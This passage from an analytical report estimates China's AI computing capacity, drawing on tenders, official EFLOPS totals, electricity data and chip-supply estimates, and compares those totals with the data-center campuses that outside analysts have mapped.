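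The buyer's address in a tender record can differ from the data center's location. A company in Shenzhen's Longgang district, on China's southern coast, sought a contractor to maintain an AI cluster that was about to pass acceptance, but its notice lists the place of work as a data center in Gui'an, in Guizhou province, several hundred kilometers inland. A database that used the buyer's address would put the computing power in the wrong province. RCR Wireless appears to have made a similar error when it linked Bloomberg's unnamed compound to a planned computing center in Urumqi, because the compound is in Yiwu, hundreds of kilometers to the east.

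Official plans can also count the same chips in two places. The Chongqing Municipal Government (2026) aims to have 100,000 PFLOPS of AI computing available by 2027, partly from a base that Chongqing is helping to build in Xinjiang. Its earlier draft, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, had a target of 110,000 PFLOPS, defined as all the AI computing that the city's hub could assign to users. That definition does not depend on where the chips are, so adding Chongqing's total to Xinjiang's would count some of them twice.

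### Purchases that never reach a tender site

Private companies generally do not have to invite public bids when they spend their own money, and some of China's largest computing deals are private. Hec Technology, a materials supplier listed in Shanghai, set up a computing business in April 2026. By July it had signed a contract worth up to 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion), its third contract worth more than 10 billion yuan in two months, according to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026). The contract's maximum value is more than 350 times the budget for Lot 1 in Guangxi.

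Outsiders know about the deal only because Hec has to inform its shareholders, and the disclosure gives few details. Hec described the customer only as a new corporate client. Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal* (2026) reports that in an earlier deal, Hec agreed to buy servers to the client's specifications and provide them once the client had accepted the project. The chips, the location and the user remain unknown. If neither company had been listed, there might have been no public sign of the contract until someone noticed the building.

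A survey based on tenders will therefore include too many schools, local governments and state carriers and too few of the internet companies that use the most AI computing. Bloomberg and Strider reduced this problem by also using registrations, company filings or announcements, but those sources contain more plans that may never be carried out.

Sensitive purchases are also missing because Chinese law exempts projects that involve state secrets from public bidding, and a buyer can remove a notice after publishing it. Buyers of restricted chips have good reason to remove notices once foreign reporters start reading them. They can also describe a chip by its performance, as Tsinghua did, or rent computing power without mentioning any chip. A fall in tenders for banned Nvidia chips could therefore mean that buyers have switched to Huawei, or only that they have become more careful about what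 they publish.

### Shrinking access from abroad

Foreign researchers have also lost access to records that remain available inside China. In 2023, the academic database CNKI suspended foreign subscribers' access to theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. That year, the financial data provider Wind also stopped giving some foreign users company ownership data. These data are particularly important for computing projects because they can show that a partnership, a project company and a listed firm are all part of one venture.

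The researchers who mapped Zhangjiakou's data centers found that some pages would not load from abroad. Such pages may still be available in China, so a failed search from abroad is poor evidence that the government has withdrawn a record.

A Xinjiang regulation on state secrets that took effect on March 1, 2026, requires the authorities to use AI and big data to monitor flows of information, according to Human Rights in China's *Weekly Brief*. The regulation may make officials more reluctant to publish details of computing projects or discuss them with foreigners, but state media continued to publish capacity figures for Yiwu after it took effect.

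As access shrinks, older copies of documents become more valuable, but other researchers may not be able to check them. C4ADS provides its data on request, while much of Strider's is proprietary. An analyst who finds a useful notice should save the whole page with its date and project number, because the number may be the only link to a later award or acceptance notice.

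## East Data West Computing and China's official totals

Strider had to build its national total largely from developers' plans. The Chinese government publishes its own totals, and since 2022 it has steered data centers to designated hubs, many of them in the energy-rich interior, through a program called East Data West Computing (东数西算). The hubs help show outsiders where to look for data centers. The totals need more care, because official bodies publish different figures and often leave out the number format.

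### Eight hubs and ten clusters

According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), the government launched the program on February 17, 2022, with a notice to start building eight hubs and ten data center clusters. A hub covers a province or a group of provinces, and a cluster is the smaller area inside it where the data centers are meant to go. The companies below are examples from Hanso's list of investors.

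| Hub | Clusters | Some of the investors |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Alibaba, VNET, China Telecom |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Huawei, ByteDance, China Mobile |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | ByteDance, Baidu, China Unicom |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | China Telecom, China Mobile |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Huawei, state carriers, banks |
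| Guizhou | Gui'an | Huawei, Tencent, banks |
| Gansu | Qingyang | China Mobile |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Tencent, Baidu, Amazon |

Three of the hubs are in the east, around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Planners wanted the western hubs to take work that can wait, such as storage, backup and offline analysis, and the eastern hubs to keep services that must respond quickly. Training AI models suits the west in principle, because a training run needs steady power for weeks and no user is waiting for a reply.

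The program's rules concern efficiency more than computing power. According to Hanso, the limits set in 2022 were a PUE below 1.25 in the east and below 1.2 in the west. A 2021 plan for new data centers also called for 60% of racks to be in use, and in 2024 the national planning commission said new data centers in the hubs would get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources. To show that it complies, a hub has to report its PUE, rack occupancy and green power, none of which reveals how many AI chips it has.

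### What the map leaves out

Most of China's AI computing is in the hubs, though the official shares for the summer of 2026 differ slightly. *已有140万PFLOPS智能算力接入全国一体化算力网试验验证平台* (Wang, 2026) gives over 80%, and a research director quoted by Internet Info Agency (2026) gives nearly 90%. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026) gives over 85% for the hubs plus three zones that coordinate computing with power supply. All three figures are compatible with a share just under 90%.

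A hub the size of the Yangtze River Delta is far too large to search with satellite images, so the clusters are more useful. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* narrows some of them further. In Zhangjiakou, for example, it finds two main groups of data centers, one in Zhangbei County with Alibaba and GDS, and one in Huailai County, on the Beijing border, with Tencent and the data center company Chindata. An analyst could start with images of those two counties instead of the whole prefecture.

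At the end of 2025, China had 42 groups of at least 10,000 linked AI chips, according to a report covered by Xinhua from the National Data Administration, the agency that coordinates the program. This gives a rough idea of how many large sites there are to find.

The list omits some important places. Sinocities points to Datong, in Shanxi province, where Chindata has a very large campus. Chindata gets most of its revenue from ByteDance, so a search limited to the clusters could miss one of China's biggest AI developers. Xinjiang was not part of the launch either, although Hanso reports that the XPCC was responsible for 37 data centers there by 2025, with ten more under construction.

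Sinocities names Ulanqab alongside Horinger as an Inner Mongolian cluster, but Hanso's map shows only Horinger. Ulanqab's data centers drew an average of about 920 MW in the first half of 2026, as calculated earlier. Data centers in Gui'an, which has a cluster named after it, used 3.367 billion kilowatt-hours from January to October, according to CCTV News' *前10月全社会用电量同比增长3.7% 制造业不断向新而行* (2026). That is an average of about 460 MW, half of Ulanqab's.

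The Gui'an figure also limits the average power that any single site there could have drawn. AFP's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes a European-style complex with a clock tower in Gui'an as Huawei's largest data center. Whatever its rated capacity, the complex can't have averaged more than 460 MW, and its average must have been well below that because Tencent and others have data centers in the same cluster.

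### Who does the counting

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes one national total and the National Data Administration another. The ministry's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), also makes its own estimates, and it has explained its method. In CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), the formula for AI computing is:

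AI computing power = sum over the last six years of (AI servers shipped in the year × average computing power of an AI server that year)

CAICT converts the result to FP32, or 32-bit numbers, and adds ordinary servers and supercomputers. It counts what manufacturers have shipped, so a server in a warehouse adds as much to the total as one that runs all day. It removes servers from the total after six years, even if they still work.

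For 2021, CAICT estimated China's total computing power at 202 EFLOPS, while the ministry reported 140. The ministry's figure was for computing "infrastructure", such as data centers, so CAICT's probably also included servers in offices, factories and laboratories.

Under CAICT's method, China had 45% of the world's AI computing in 2021 and the United States had 28%. Tao cites 2025 estimates from Epoch AI of roughly 15% for China and 70% for the United States. American companies bought huge numbers of chips between those dates, which explains part of the reversal, but the two organizations also count different things.

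Officials now monitor some of the computing directly. The ministry has built an automated national monitoring system, and in September 2026 it announced that coordinated monitoring covered the whole country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Gao and Xiang report that the National Data Administration's own platform covered 1,450 EFLOPS at the end of July, or 59% of the agency's national total. The figure for the other 1,000 EFLOPS must come from other sources, such as reports by provinces and operators.

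### From 246 to 2,592 EFLOPS

The latest official figure for China's AI computing is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) attributes this to the ministry but does not give the number format. The format is probably FP16, because the ministry's June figure was in FP16, according to *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026).

| Date | Total | Published by | What it covers | Format |
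|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 246 EFLOPS | Ministry | All computing | FP32 |
| September 2024 | 268 EFLOPS | National Data Administration | All computing | FP32 |
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | Ministry | AI computing | FP16 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | National Data Administration | AI computing | FP16 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | Ministry | AI computing | FP16 |
| June 2026 | 2,400 EFLOPS | National Institute of Data Development | AI computing | Not stated |
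| July 2026 | 2,450 EFLOPS | National Data Administration | AI computing | FP16 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | Ministry | AI computing | Not stated |

The first two rows belong to a different series from the rest. A chart that joined the two series would show China's computing power more than tripling in the year to June 2025, but much of that rise would come from the change of format.

The two totals for June 2026 differ by only 10%, but mixing the two sources can distort growth rates. The ministry's 146% rise implies that it counted about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. Comparing that with the data agency's 1,590 EFLOPS for December would suggest that China's computing capacity grew by about 50% in three months.

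Some figures have no clear date. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reached 1.882 Million PFlops* (Song, 2026), published at the end of June, gives a total of 1,882 EFLOPS but not the date it applies to. The total fits best in the spring of 2026, but a reader could easily mistake it for a third June total.

Tao cites a forecast from the market research company IDC of 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, about a third below the official 1,590. IDC publishes research on the subject with Inspur, a Chinese server maker, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026), so IDC had no obvious reason to understate the market. Either Chinese companies installed chips much faster than IDC expected, or officials counted equipment that IDC did not.

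### How formats and plans distort comparisons

Going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers can increase a chip's speed by far more than going from 16-bit to 8-bit, which doubles it. The graphics card in Tsinghua's specification, for example, had to be 16 times as fast at 16-bit precision as at 32-bit. China's 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS covered all computing, measured at 32-bit precision, so the 788 EFLOPS of AI computing, measured at 16-bit, is not evidence that the country had beaten the target.

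New chips support still more number formats. Huawei's machine with 1,024 linked Ascend 950s provides 1 EFLOPS at 8 bits or 2 EFLOPS at 4 bits, according to *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026). At 16 bits it would probably provide about 0.5 EFLOPS. A local government could therefore report the same machine as 0.5, 1 or 2 EFLOPS.

Regional figures often omit the number format. Hanso's table of progress in the hubs lists 22.8 EFLOPS in FP32 for Zhangjiakou, 31 in FP16 for Ningxia, and no format for most of the others. Its 2024 figures add up to 278 EFLOPS even without the Yangtze River Delta, more than the 268 EFLOPS reported for the whole country that September, so the table must mix formats. It also lists exactly 50.6 EFLOPS for both Shaoguan and Inner Mongolia, which may be a copying error.

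Mixed formats can also exaggerate AI's share of a region's computing. Suppose a province has equal amounts of AI and ordinary computing in FP32. If officials restate only the AI half in FP16, and its chips are 16 times as fast in that format, AI's share rises from 50% to 94%. CCTV News reports an AI share of 98% for Guizhou, and Lian (2026) gives 96% for Hohhot. Both shares could be correct without almost all the servers running AI. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives totals that imply 74%. That lower share may reflect a different format as much as a different mix of servers.

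Plans are a separate problem because they can far exceed running capacity. Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia, aims for 800 EFLOPS by 2027, although the whole region had 31 at the end of 2024. Hanso found the target in government documents but calls it seemingly unfeasible. China Daily reports that China Mobile's AI data centers have a "contracted scale" of more than 7 GW, which refers to agreements, not running equipment. The national target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, almost four times the total for September 2026.

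### What 788 EFLOPS means in chips

An H100 performs 0.989 PFLOPS at FP16, without the doubling for sparsity. The official total for mid-2025 therefore converts to:

788,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS per H100 ≈ 797,000 H100s

Reaching the same total would take about 1.05 million Huawei Ascend 910Cs or 5.3 million Nvidia H20s. If the September 2026 figure is also in FP16, it equals about 2.6 million H100s, or a little over two data centers like Colossus 2.

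This conversion makes the official claim comparable with estimates for individual sites. The total could consist of many more, slower chips rather than 800,000 actual H100s. It also doesn't show whether the chips were in use or could work together. A company can't train one large model on 800,000 chips scattered among hundreds of owners as it could on a single campus. Independent estimates of how many chips China has made and bought test the total more directly.

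### Checking the totals against electricity

Electricity statistics come from the power industry, so they do not depend on data center owners' claims about their chips. China's data centers used 22.9 billion kilowatt-hours in the first quarter of 2026, an average of 10.6 GW, according to a widely used figure attributed to the China Electricity Council.

Later data are consistent with this amount. Consumption was 40.28 billion kilowatt-hours from January to May, including 9.05 billion in May, according to council figures in *互联网数据服务业用电同比增超四成，AI热潮正转化为真实电力需求* (Zhu, 2026). If the first-quarter figure is right, April consumption was 8.3 billion, between the first-quarter monthly average of 7.6 billion and the May figure.

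But these statistics cover only the "internet data services" industry, which seems to account for well under half of the electricity used by China's data centers. Economic Daily's *数据中心建设强化“算电协同”* (2026) puts the consumption of all data centers at 196 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of 22.4 GW. The growth rate in CCTV News implies that internet data services averaged only about 8.7 GW from January to October that year. The category probably leaves out many data centers that belong to telecom carriers, banks and other companies whose main business is something else. The 10.6 GW is therefore too low for all Chinese data centers, and it doesn't measure AI alone because the category includes ordinary cloud computing.

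The larger figure fits the official rack count. China had 10.85 million standard racks in mid-2025 and an average PUE of 1.42, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Chinese statistics count each 2.5 kW of capacity as one standard rack. At the 71.4% occupancy rate that Zhou and Tang report for mid-2026, the occupied racks would need about 27 GW at full power, including cooling. An average of 22.4 GW is plausible because few servers run at full power all the time.

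Electricity use is another check on the growth in AI computing. The National Energy Administration's *2026年1-9月全社会用电量同比增长3.9%* (2026) puts electricity use by internet data services at 9.8 billion kilowatt-hours in September, up 35.4% from a year earlier. That is an average of about 13.6 GW, an increase of 3.6 GW. Over the same year, the ministry's total rose by about 1,540 EFLOPS. The table shows how much power that increase in computing would require with different chips, using the power per chip from earlier estimates and a PUE of 1.25, typical of new data centers in the hubs.

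| If all the new computing came from | Chips needed | Power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s | 1.6 million | 2.7 GW |
| Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 2.0 million | 4.0 GW |
| Nvidia H20s | 10.4 million | 10.2 GW |

The official growth is physically possible if most of the new chips were about as efficient as the 910C or better. If they were mostly H20s, the increase in the category would be far too small. But the test is loose, because some of the new AI chips may be in data centers outside the category, and ordinary computing also grew.

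Even the growth rates depend on which customers the statistics include. Xinhua reports that internet data services in the five southern provinces served by China Southern Power Grid used 55.1% more electricity in the first nine months of 2026, while several hundred data centers that the company monitors used only 26.8% more. New data centers could explain the difference if the monitored group does not include them. The company may also have reclassified existing customers as internet data services.

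### Empty racks and reasons to overstate

National rack occupancy rose from just over 55% in 2021, according to CAICT, to 71.4% in mid-2026. The Chinese term, 上架率, means the share of racks with equipment in them. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) translates it as "utilization rate", which English readers could take to mean that computers were busy 71.4% of the time.

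Some western clusters have been much emptier. In 2025, a Beijing telecommunications association found that only 34% to 41% of racks in Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei were in use, Hanso reports. Many data centers there stored data instead of processing it, and analysts began to call the program "Eastern Data Western Storage."

Part of the problem was the cost of sending data. A private one-gigabit-per-second line cost about 160,000 yuan a month, which could be 75% of the total cost of some tasks. Data from Qingyang went west to Lanzhou before heading east. Another obstacle was that programs written for one kind of chip often would not run on another.

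The situation has probably improved since then. Data centers in Gui'an used 41% more electricity in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier, so customers were either filling empty racks or moving into new halls. Chipmakers told Yang in July 2026 that computing power was in short supply. They have an interest in saying so, and older halls could still have empty racks during such a shortage. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, has said that policy is shifting its focus from building facilities to whether businesses can use them, according to China Daily. This suggests that officials still see unused capacity as a problem.

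Local governments have had good reasons to build too much and to report high totals. Hanso cites accounts of officials who built data centers without a clear plan for using them, and of others who exploited the system to collect subsidies. Zhongwei now pays builders only after they have found customers and installed the equipment, which suggests it used to pay for empty buildings. Tao writes that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for large data centers with domestic chips. Operators there therefore have a reason to register as much qualifying capacity as they can.

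Guizhou also has large debts. In 2024, it ranked 30th among Chinese provinces on debt relative to revenue, according to research cited by AFP. A high computing total helps its leaders justify the spending.

The official totals could also be too low. A company with smuggled Nvidia chips would be unlikely to connect them to a government monitoring platform, and a private developer may see no benefit in reporting its full capacity. But local governments supply much of the information, and their incentives mostly favor reporting higher figures.

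### Wuhu

In Wuhu, a city in Anhui province, announced investment looks different from what outsiders can find on the ground. Wuhu is part of East Data West Computing, but it is in eastern China and serves the area around Shanghai. Announced investment in its data center cluster totals $37 billion from 15 companies.

That is about 260 billion yuan. By June 2024, all eight hubs together had received only 43.5 billion yuan in direct investment, according to Hanso, or more than 200 billion including the further spending that officials attributed to that investment. Wuhu's investors could not have spent their total by then, and much of it was probably for later phases. Sinocities also found that companies across the program had announced nearly 75% of a planned 400 billion yuan, but some of the projects had not started construction.

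At the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI uses for Horinger, including chips, Huawei's 197 MW campus in Wuhu would cost about $7.4 billion, a fifth of the announced $37 billion. The remaining $29.6 billion would pay for nearly 790 MW, an average of 56 MW for each of the other 14 companies. Cottier and Bye searched the main hubs and found no other site in Wuhu likely to match Horinger, but they did not rule out a group of smaller ones. Chinese construction costs are also lower than Epoch AI assumes, so the full investment should buy even more capacity. Images of Huawei's campus therefore confirm one large project, but most of the announced investment remains unaccounted for.

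Wuhu's official computing target looks low compared with Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus there. Hanso reports that the whole cluster aims to exceed 45 EFLOPS by 2027, but doesn't give the number format. If Epoch AI's estimate of 53,000 H100e is right, Huawei's campus alone would already have about 52 EFLOPS at FP16. The target may be in FP32, or officials may have set it before Huawei expanded its plans. Epoch AI could also have overestimated the campus. An overestimate of only 15% would mean that the campus's actual capacity is about equal to the target for the whole cluster.

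There is less evidence about who uses Wuhu. Hanso lists DeepSeek as an investor only because a DeepSeek model runs on the cluster. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so another company or the city itself could have installed it. Hanso also writes that the program helps DeepSeek train its models, but the fact that a finished model runs in Wuhu does not prove this.

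## Checking the Chinese sites against the supply of chips

Outsiders can also estimate China's computing power without looking at any buildings, by adding up the chips that Chinese companies could have obtained:

China's computing power = legal imports + smuggled chips + chips made in China + chips rented abroad

Chinese companies rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. The companies' other chips should be in China, so outsiders can compare their total with the sites they have mapped.

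### ChinaTalk's count

In spring 2026, Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, published a count of this kind in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Zakaria estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Origin of the chips | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 H100e | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
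| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 H100e | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 H100e | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.82 million H100e. The count covers chips obtained up to roughly the end of 2025.

ChinaTalk is most confident about legal imports, because the sellers are listed companies whose filings show much of what they sold to China. The largest item is about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100e. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, adds 116,000. Sales of the older A100 to China are harder to estimate because Nvidia sold it worldwide, whereas it designed the H800 and H20 for China.

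Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e made by Chinese companies. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 70,500, and eight smaller chipmakers supply the rest.

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much computing Chinese companies need to train and run their models. He too arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and neither analyst saw the other's figure until both had finished. Corvino considers this method less precise than counting chips and admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. Given the width of Zakaria's interval, the close agreement must be partly luck. It also doesn't show how many of the chips are in China, because a model runs equally well on chips rented abroad.

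### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk took its figure for 2024, about 140,000 chips, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random thousands of times and records the spread of results. The median was initially 240,000 H100e. US prosecutors then accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and adding that case raised the median to 312,000.

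Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates:

- **Diversion** starts with public allegations that chips left legal supply chains, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected. The median is 530,000.
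- **Resale** multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles, and allows for buyers who bypass the market. The median is 700,000.

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but the inventory gap does not establish where they went. The share of smuggling that is detected is even less certain. Epoch AI assumes it is about a quarter, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

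Much of the difference between the two totals comes from the type of chip. For 2025, ChinaTalk's estimate implies 216,000 smuggled chips and Epoch AI's 280,000, a gap of 30%. The gap widens to 54% in H100e because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s. Both estimates also build on CNAS's work, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The newest figure is higher still. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Assuming that figure is IT power, the chips would amount to about 1.1 million H100e if they were all H100s, or 1.8 million if they provided as much computing per watt as Colossus 2, which has newer chips. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the claim, so outsiders cannot check most of it.

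The public part of their evidence is trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. Most of that gap has an innocent cause. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first sends them, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Nanos and colleagues rely more on prices. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost 350,000 to 450,000 each on average, presumably in dollars, which is far too much for ordinary machines. They estimate that this trade was worth at least $11 billion in 2026. Servers at that price probably contain AI chips, but the shipments may have been legal, since Washington began licensing some H200 exports that year.

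Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a narrower comparison for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the ratio of value to computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. That is well within either estimate of smuggling, though some of the servers could have been ordinary goods that passed through a third country.

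### Huawei's output

Estimates of Huawei's past production agree fairly well. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, or 1.31 million in total. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, gives a total of 1.25 million.

Huawei's stockpiled parts offer a partial check. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million computing dies from TSMC before that supply ended, and China bought enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the dies, for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one. Epoch AI puts sales up to March 2026 at 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs. Those chips would have required about 2.4 million dies, which Huawei could have covered from the TSMC stock alone.

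Estimates for 2026 differ much more. Patel and colleagues expected foreign memory to run out, leaving enough Chinese-made HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs unless smugglers brought in more memory. A year later, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026. Even if all of them were the slower Ascend 950, which is equivalent to about half an H100, they would total 750,000 H100e. According to the Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, expects far fewer, 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, which is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100e.

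The gap between those two forecasts is at least 350,000 H100e, more than outsiders have mapped in all of China. Memory is the main reason for the uncertainty. Epoch AI also considers HBM the bottleneck and calculates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

### Chips rented abroad

The largest component of ChinaTalk's estimate, the computing that Chinese companies use abroad, is also the least certain. Zakaria started with the known data centers, chiefly a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese customers, but none would answer.

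*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a rough upper limit on how much China could rent. It starts with the approximately 20 million H100e of American chips sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out computing, and capacity set aside for leading American AI developers. This leaves about 9 million H100e available to rent. ChinaTalk's figure of one million H100e would be 11% of that, which is plausible, but half or twice as much would be plausible too.

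These chips matter for judging what Chinese AI developers can do, but an analyst searching Inner Mongolia will not find them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes an earlier Epoch AI database, warns that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. Including rented chips in the total would make the map of China look less complete than it is.

The rented share may soon shrink because the US Commerce Department issued a rule on November 19, 2026, that closes the loophole allowing Chinese developers to rent American chips in overseas data centers, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). Rhodium, a research firm, estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, and an end to H200 licenses, would widen the American lead in computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. That implies about half of the computing power Chinese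 companies would otherwise have in 2027 depends on these three sources.

### From the end of 2025 to late 2026

ChinaTalk's count is almost a year old, and China has added many chips since. In a forecast from early 2026, Chinese companies would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s during the year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e per B300, the central figure is 800,000 H100e. Legally imported H200s were forecast to make up about 60% of this and Huawei's chips about 25%, with the rest being smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through intermediaries.

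The H200 part looks too high, given Beijing's limits on imports. The Huawei part, about 200,000 H100e, looks too low if Somala and Bye are right. These errors could largely cancel out. Adding 800,000 to ChinaTalk's 1.82 million gives 2.6 million H100e, which happens to match the official total for September 2026 if that figure is in FP16.

IFP's estimate from October 2026 is much higher. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that IFP puts China's total at 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million rented abroad. That leaves about 3.6 million in China, twice ChinaTalk's figure for the end of 2025. IFP expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented, but it made that forecast before the new American rule.

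Doubling in ten months would require more smuggling than ChinaTalk assumed. Replacing its estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e with the 1.1 to 1.8 million implied by SemiAnalysis, and adding nine months of Huawei's production at Somala and Bye's rate, gives a total of 3.0 to 3.7 million. IFP's figure is therefore possible, but it depends on smuggling, the part of the supply that is hardest to verify. IFP also campaigns for tighter controls on smuggling and renting, and a high estimate strengthens its case. A range of 2.6 to 3.6 million H100e is reasonable to compare with the mapped sites.

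### The share that outsiders have located

Epoch AI has published estimates for at least five Chinese campuses with chips in operation.

| Campus | IT power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| Huawei, Wuhu | 197 MW | 53,000 H100e |
| Envision, Ulanqab | 118 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e |
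| Total | 875 MW | 337,000 H100e |

VNET, Horinger and Zhangbei alone come to 236,000 H100e. The five Chinese sites together have less than a quarter of the computing power of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now puts at 1,475,000 H100e.

The five campuses that outsiders have located hold between 9% and 13% of the AI computing capacity in China, depending on whether the total is 3.6 or 2.6 million H100e.

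At the end of 2025, Horinger had about 19,000 H100e, VNET 123,000 and Zhangbei about 16,000, for a total of 158,000. Including all of Wuhu, which may not have been fully open, would raise this to 211,000. These totals are 9% to 12% of ChinaTalk's 1.82 million, so mapping has only just kept pace with the growth in supply. Using the later total of 337,000 would give 19%, which is too high because two of Horinger's three running buildings and the whole Envision campus opened after the period that ChinaTalk covers.

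The located share could be anywhere from 5% to 18%, even before allowing for errors in the site estimates. ChinaTalk's domestic total for the end of 2025 would be 1.15 million H100e if every component were at the bottom of its range, and 3.0 million if every component were at the top.

### Where the other nine tenths could be

With 3.6 million H100e in China, about 3.3 million are unaccounted for, enough to fill 40 campuses like Horinger. That many campuses probably do not exist, since Cottier and Bye found only two others in the main hubs that are likely to match Horinger.

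The missing chips are most likely at small sites. If they were spread evenly over the 250 or so AI computing centers that a Chinese researcher counted in 2024, each center would have about 13,000 H100e. At the efficiency of Horinger's newer buildings, each would need 27 MW. Epoch AI acknowledges that data centers under 100 MW are harder to find and can add up to a significant amount.

Smuggled chips are especially likely to be scattered. Epoch AI reports that one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Three hundred H100s need about 0.4 MW, so a company could put them in part of an ordinary rented hall without adding cooling units. Nvidia also does not service smuggled chips, which makes a large cluster of them hard to maintain.

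Rented halls also hide larger purchases. VNET had more than 1,000 MW of wholesale capacity in service in June 2026, about a fifth of it at the Ulanqab campus. Some of the rest may hold AI servers alongside ordinary ones, but the company does not say which. Rooftop equipment is a poor guide to the number of AI chips in mixed buildings like these, or in buildings whose cooling is piped in from outside.

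The database mostly covers data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so it misses some older chips. Before the end of 2023, Chinese companies legally bought A100s, A800s, H800s and a few AMD chips, totaling about 218,000 H100e. Most of those probably went into older buildings. ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have since failed, so its total may include some that no longer work.

Other chips are in warehouses or on their way to a data center. If Huawei sells 1.5 million chips a year and each goes into use four months after its sale, 500,000 would be sold but not yet in use at any time. Even if each is equivalent to only half an H100, together they would equal 250,000 H100e, three quarters of the combined capacity of the five mapped campuses.

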